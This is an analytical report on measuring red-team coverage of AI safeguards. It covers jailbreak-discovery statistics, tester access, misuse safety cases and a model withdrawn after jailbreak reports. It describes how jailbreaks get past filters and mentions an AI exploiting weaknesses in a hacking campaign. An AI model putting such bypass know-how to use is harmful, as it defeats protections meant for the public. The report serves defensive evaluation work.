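At 12 hours, a tester could see that the fuzzer was still finding a new path every minute or two and that it was worth continuing. By 24 hours, the expected wait for a new path was about 15 minutes. The estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated at 24 hours. The total by then seemed to be about 5,400, so the 12-hour estimate was too high.

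The fuzzer never crashed the library. Because a crash would have counted as a new species, the chance that the next input would cause a crash could be no higher than the chance that it would reveal a new species. A red team with no successes could similarly classify its failures, perhaps by counting the different combinations of filters that an attack got past before something stopped it. If new combinations keep appearing, a full break could be among those the team hasn't seen.

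When some attacks succeed, testers can treat each attack method as a species and estimate how many they have not yet seen. Suppose a team logs 400 successful attacks that use 30 methods, eight of them seen once and four seen twice. The chance that the next success uses a new method is about 8/400, or 2%. The estimated total is 38 methods, which leaves eight unseen, and another 400 successes should reveal about five of them.

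These figures depend on how the team sorts attacks into methods, because finer categories produce more methods that appear only once. They also assume that successes are independent. Most attack families in Gray Swan's second competition came from one person each, and counting every copy as a separate discovery would make those methods look common and the list look nearly complete. A better count is the number of people who found each method independently. The team should log repeats as well as first discoveries, with the method, the person who used it and the total number of attempts. A bounty that pays only for new methods discourages people from reporting the repeats that this calculation needs.

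Some computer scientists doubted that testers could extrapolate from software tests. Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because physical systems change smoothly, but software can behave differently on the next input. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that newer statistical methods work even when the untested cases don't resemble the tested ones. The methods still require the next inputs to come from the same process, and Böhme's claims cover only inputs that the same fuzzer could generate.

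Even a single fuzzer can change its behaviour enough to make a forecast wrong. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, its inputs had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%, because this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked. A human attacker who discovers a productive idea would cause the same kind of jump. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the sample, which would limit a two-week red team to forecasting at most two more weeks.

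Böhme also describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. A red team that tracked its discovery rate could at least show whether it was still finding new methods when it stopped.

### What the overlap between teams can reveal

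In the earlier example, two red teams found 20 and 15 jailbreaks with three in common, which suggested a total of about 100. If the first team finds n₁, the second finds n₂ and m are the same, the general estimate is

n₁ × n₂ / m

In the example, the teams found 32 different jailbreaks, 29 of them once and three twice. If each team counts as one sample, the species formula gives 102, which is nearly the same answer.

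The estimate is imprecise because it divides by an overlap of only three jailbreaks. Chance could produce three matches when the expected number was anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true total could be anywhere from about 35 to nearly 500. If the teams find no jailbreaks in common, the formula gives no estimate, although the result suggests that many remain undiscovered. A third and fourth team would narrow the range and might show whether some kinds of jailbreak are much easier to find than others.

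The teams have to attack the same version of the model and keep their findings from each other until the end. If both begin with the same public list of techniques, their findings will overlap more than those of independent teams would, and the estimate will be too low. Each team should record every jailbreak it finds, the date, the hours spent and the sources it started from. Someone also has to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same, preferably by a rule written before either team begins. Developers often have several teams test the same model, so they may already have much of this information, but a team that reads another's report before starting spoils the comparison.

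The overlap gives an estimate of how many jailbreaks remain, but not of how long an attacker would take to find them. A hundred remaining jailbreaks might take a day or a decade to find, so a forecast also needs the discovery times.

### Extra access in place of extra time

When testing time is limited, a developer can give testers more access. It can tell them which filter stopped an attack, let them rewind a conversation, explain the design of the defence, or provide the model's weights. The developer hopes that a well-informed tester will find in two weeks what would take an outsider months.

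Testers who can see a model's output probabilities can sometimes easily calculate how many tries this access saves. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of an exact answer in a single pass through the model. An outsider who could only sample answers would need about a million tries, on average, to see a one-in-a-million answer once, but only about 100 to see an answer with a 1% chance. The number of tries saved therefore depends on how rare the weakness is, which testers don't know in advance. The calculation also covers only one exact wording, while an attacker would accept any wording that helped.

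Knowledge of the defence is harder to convert into an equivalent amount of attack time. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat MELON more often when it had information about how the defence worked. Measuring that gain in time would require running the search without the information until it succeeded as often, which might never happen. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw success level off in this way when they developed attacks on a small model and tried them on a larger one.

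The number of ordinary tries that one try with access is worth may change as testing continues, even when both groups keep improving. Suppose that p, the chance that one try breaks a given request, follows a Beta distribution across requests, with a = 0.1 and b = 1 without access and a = 1 and b = 10 with it. Both groups break 9% of requests on the first try. To reach 40%, testers with access need about seven tries per request and testers without it need 100. To reach 52%, testers with access need 11 and testers without it need 1,000. One try with access is therefore worth one ordinary try at the start, about 15 at 40% and about 90 at 52%.

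Researchers have no agreed rate for converting extra access into testing time, partly for these reasons and partly because the experiment needed to measure it is expensive. A developer would have to randomly assign similarly skilled testers to ordinary or extra access, keep the model and its safeguards fixed, and let the ordinary group continue until it caught up. Qualified testers are scarce and breaks of strong models are rare, so the result would be imprecise. It might also apply only to that model, since knowing which filter blocked an attack helps little if there is only one filter.

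Extra access can also lead testers to attacks that outsiders could not carry out, such as a search that needs far more queries than an ordinary account could make before being banned. Testers can partly correct for this by repeating their successful attacks from an ordinary account and recording how far they get before the developer notices. They should also log which privileges each attack used, so that readers can tell which attacks needed special access and which only needed more time.

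## Can a limited test justify releasing a model?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can see how its safeguards hold up under months of attack. It can defend that decision with a safety case, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how one might work. The paper's hypothetical developer offers a hosted model that, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm, so the argument depends on the safeguards. Several UK AISI staff co-wrote the paper, including Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team.

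### From hours of attack to expected harm

The developer claims that the guarded model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and that they spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

Experts first list harmful requests that such a person would need to make. Each red team member then tries to get answers, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Banning testers would use up their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new one.

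An "uplift model" then converts these times into expected harm per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R without the model and again with the guarded model. The difference is the harm that the release adds. (The paper's formula for the first case prints the success curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

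The safeguards change p(t). Suppose attackers make Q requests per week, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) weeks. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

With enough time, an attacker can reach the same chance of success against a guarded model as against an unguarded one. The safeguards reduce harm because some attackers give up before then.

In an invented example, 100 novices start an attempt each year, and the share still working after t weeks is e^(−t/10), so they last ten weeks on average. Those who finish the work have a 10% chance of causing the harm. The work takes 60 weeks without the model and 20 weeks with an unguarded one, and the safeguards add another 20. The number of successful attacks per year is then

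100 × 0.1 × e^(−t/10)

where t is the total time needed. This gives 0.02 without the model, 1.35 with an unguarded model and 0.18 with a guarded one. Releasing the guarded model adds 0.16 successful attacks a year, or about one every six years. The table shows how that figure responds to a change in one input at a time.

| Change | Added successes per year | Compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
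| None | 0.16 | – |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.32 | 2 times |
| Safeguards cost 10 weeks, not 20 | 0.47 | 3 times |
| Attackers last 20 weeks on average, not 10 | 0.86 | 5.4 times |
| A free universal jailbreak circulates, so safeguards cost no time | 1.33 | 8.4 times |

Of the developer's inputs, attackers' patience is the one where an error of a factor of two matters most, because doubling their patience has the same effect as halving the time needed for every part of the work. A red team can't measure patience, so the developer has to ask experts on terrorism or crime to estimate it.

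A short test also supports much less than 20 weeks of delay. Suppose the red team finds nothing in two weeks and the developer credits the safeguards with exactly two weeks of delay. The release would then add 1.08 successes a year, only 18% fewer than with no safeguards. To claim 20 weeks, the developer would have to assume that novices take ten times as long as its testers. UK AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts, but gives no multiple. Even a correct multiple would no longer apply once an expert published a jailbreak that novices could copy.

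### Correcting the estimate after release

Clymer and colleagues think safeguards may weaken after release, when many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. The developer in their example therefore keeps its red team working for months and lets it search the internet and black markets. The developer also retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

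Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who were partway through an attempt continued from where they were at the faster pace of someone with an unguarded model. In the example run, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because each attempt was slow. The inputs were illustrative, and the researchers call the one-month limit arbitrary.

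This makes the developer's response at least as important as the original test. The red team could be badly wrong about E(r), and the release might still be defensible if the developer discovered the error and acted within the month. The error is hardest to discover when attackers keep a jailbreak to themselves, although the jailbreak then helps fewer people.

The response has to come before the harm is done. That may be possible for a biological weapon that takes a novice months to make. It is much less likely for hacking, since in one example from the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude needed only one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. They also describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that a developer who chooses every input cautiously may be "crying wolf".

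### Strong attackers and false reassurance

Security engineers have traditionally expected a defence to do more than reduce the number of novices who succeed. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Nasr and colleagues followed this tradition in their attacks on 12 defences.

No leading model is likely to meet that standard. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. A test that every model fails can't help a developer decide whether to release a model or wait for better safeguards, unless the developer is prepared to release none. But the strongest attacker still matters when others can freely copy the attack, as in the last row of the table. Once an expert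 has spent six months breaking the safeguards, everyone else could then get past them with almost no effort.

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater", which reassures regulators without solving the problem. All six exercises they reviewed found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams usually lack the power to block one. Only half of the cases included published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost.

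More time alone would not have answered this criticism, since two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. The developers may have fixed what the testers found, so the six releases don't prove that the exercises were theatre. But Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fixes were sufficient. They also credit red teaming with revealing, in every case, harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

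One of their recommended questions, which the developer should answer before testing starts, is what level of risk would be acceptable. A safety case answers it by setting a threshold above which the developer won't release the model. But a developer that wants to release can still choose inputs that keep the estimate below the threshold. In the example, assuming that novices take ten times as long as testers, rather than five times, cuts the estimated harm by two thirds. Outsiders need to see that assumption as well as the final estimate.

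### Safeguards that buy time

Another reply to the demand for perfect robustness is that delay can be valuable in itself. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner points out that once one developer has reached a dangerous capability, matching it quickly becomes cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to keep the capability from everyone would take increasingly invasive controls and would still fail. Toner proposes treating the interval before it spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare.

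UK AISI argues in its case for safeguards that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay cheap, broad access to a harmful capability, even if they can't prevent every misuse. *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025) also stresses the importance of keeping a gap between defensive and malicious uses.

On this view, safeguards have to last only until attackers can get an equally capable model without them. UK AISI estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A developer whose two-week test found no successful attacks would then have to argue that its safeguards will last about nine to 17 times as long as the test, which is still a large extrapolation but doesn't require them to last indefinitely.

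The delay only helps if people use it. Toner's suggestions include helping the operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-driven attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving disease detection. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise call for adaptation as well as restrictions on what models can do. In the uplift model, such measures reduce the damage from an attack or its chance of success. In the invented example, halving the damage would reduce expected harm from users of the guarded model as much as safeguards that delayed them seven weeks longer.

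Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the preparations too difficult, to prevent huge damage. The buffer also varies by attacker. It may last six months against most novices, but only seven hours against a team that can find a universal jailbreak in that time. The argument therefore supports releasing a model when the main worry is a large number of weak attackers, but is less convincing when a few skilled ones could do most of the harm.

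### What developers treat as enough

Developers describe their standards in different terms, so their test results are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says a misuse safety case should show that the risk is "tolerably low". The developer can argue either that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that its safeguards control it.

Anthropic had to make the second kind of argument for Fable 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that it expected motivated adversaries, including people who could profit from cyberattacks, and that its safeguards had to withstand sustained and sophisticated attempts to bypass them. According to the June system card, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons. These attackers are more formidable than the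 novices in the example safety case, so an argument covering only novices would leave out much of the danger.

Anthropic treated several days of continuous attack by top experts as enough effort. It also aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or require great effort to produce, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. The card concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model largely because it had become more confident in the safeguards.

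OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after blocking the universal cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported, whereas the absence of a universal jailbreak was an important part of Anthropic's case for Fable 5. By September, Anthropic was describing its results for Fable 5.1 by severity, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This claim is weaker than finding no jailbreak, but more relevant to public safety.

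Anthropic also said that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Clymer and colleagues would instead compare the added harm with a fixed threshold. If other companies release riskier models, Anthropic's standard becomes easier to meet, even though the danger to the public has grown.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private companies spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on June 9.

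UK AISI was still extending its partial jailbreak. In a post that day, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Davies said the jailbreak at first extracted harmful answers to single questions and later "sometimes" got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE reports that UK AISI called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The letter came from the Commerce Department and was signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It did so late the same day, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI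 models* (Kahn, 2026).

The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a possible jailbreak. On June 30, Anthropic said the order came after the government learned of the report by Amazon researchers. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the Commerce Department.

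The bypass was therefore very probably the trigger. But the evidence comes from Anthropic and the press, and the letter does not show how much weight officials gave the bypass. SiliconANGLE could not tell whether UK AISI's jailbreak played a part. Everyone lost access for a separate reason, which is that Anthropic had no way to apply an order about nationality to individual users.

In its June 12 account of the Amazon report, Anthropic described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it added that Fable 5 had, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

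These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced on harder targets. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result of the tests, says the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

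Part of the disagreement comes from how the filters work. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach the dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A test that counts every answer to a request the filters should have blocked as a success would score a probably harmless answer inside the margin the same as working ransomware.

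Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and said the remaining answers weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic had allowed for narrow jailbreaks in its safety argument, so this one didn't contradict its claims. The company objected that recalling models over a finding like this would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The government may have had a stricter standard or additional information. More hours of testing before launch would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides had not agreed in advance on what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall.

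### Agreeing on how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores a cyber jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing capabilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

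A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets level 0. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would probably get that level too. The draft illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would get level 0 because every scanner can detect it.

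The rule measures what an attacker gains from this particular model, which a government needs to know before recalling it. But it makes one developer's score depend on its competitors' safeguards. If a poorly guarded rival model already gives the same help, a bypass of the better-guarded model scores zero, although the public faces the danger either way.

The scale also covers only reported jailbreaks. A severe jailbreak that a well-funded group keeps secret would not appear in the results until someone else found it or the developer noticed an attack. Agreement on severity would help a developer and a government decide how to respond to a jailbreak, but they would still need a separate estimate of how much effort the next one will take.

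### Testing that continues after release

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change. They recommend listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding expire automatically when any of them stops being true. Some checks would run continuously, while a new release or serious incident would prompt another review. A new filter or a much stronger attacking model could be reason enough to repeat a red-team test.

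A standing bounty brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire. Anthropic opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June episode. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls below what a novice might pay. If a universal jailbreak sold for $500, an estimate that novices need 20 weeks to get past the safeguards would no longer hold. But the developer can't learn much from a bounty about people who expect to earn more by using a jailbreak than by reporting it.

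Staged access limits the damage while the developer learns. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend important software, and offered the public Fable 5, which passes risky requests to a weaker model. In June, the government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls on both models. But vetted partners have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of what criminals will do. The main benefit of staged access is that fewer people can attack the model.

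Monitoring accounts can slow attackers down. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although some customers disliked the change. Suppose an attacker loses 50 accounts while developing a jailbreak and needs a day to replace each one. That adds about seven weeks, enough to halve the number of successful attacks in the example. A group with thousands of accounts ready would lose almost no time.

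Repairs limit how long a discovered jailbreak stays useful. Fable 5 came back with a new filter 19 days after the order, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. But the model was offline during the repair, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm attackers could have done during an ordinary repair, when the model stays online. The episode does show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which is the last resort in the example safety case.

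Repairs that broaden a filter also risk switching more ordinary users to the weaker model. SecurityWeek cites early data showing that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch. A developer under commercial pressure may later narrow its filters, and testers would then have to check whether the old jailbreaks had started working again.

These measures make it easier to justify releasing a hosted model after a limited test, because the developer can keep looking for mistakes and correcting them. They depend on people who will report jailbreaks, enough staff to respond, and a commitment to restrict access if repairs fail. They give much less protection against an attack that succeeds in hours and causes irreversible damage.

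### Models that a developer cannot recall

These measures don't give the developer control over copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Staged access ends when the weights become public. The developer can't see how people use the model on their own computers, and banning their accounts doesn't affect those copies. Bounties and further testing can still reveal flaws, and the developer can warn the public about them, but it can't make anyone install a repair or delete the model.

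In the invented example, attackers would then need almost no extra effort to get past the safeguards, and the release would add about 1.33 successes a year instead of 0.16. A developer therefore has to test an open-weight model as if attackers had already removed its safeguards. It can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that society can withstand the misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention the second argument but don't include it in their safety case. UK AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills, though it isn't clear how well this works in practice.

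Even a sound test of capability can go out of date, because people keep building better tools around the same weights. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside tools raised leading models' average success rate on a set of software engineering problems by almost 40%. The difference had narrowed by 2025, but Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in wide use much better at hacking. The developer of a hosted model could then restrict access, but after an open release the only remaining option is to strengthen the systems they might attack.
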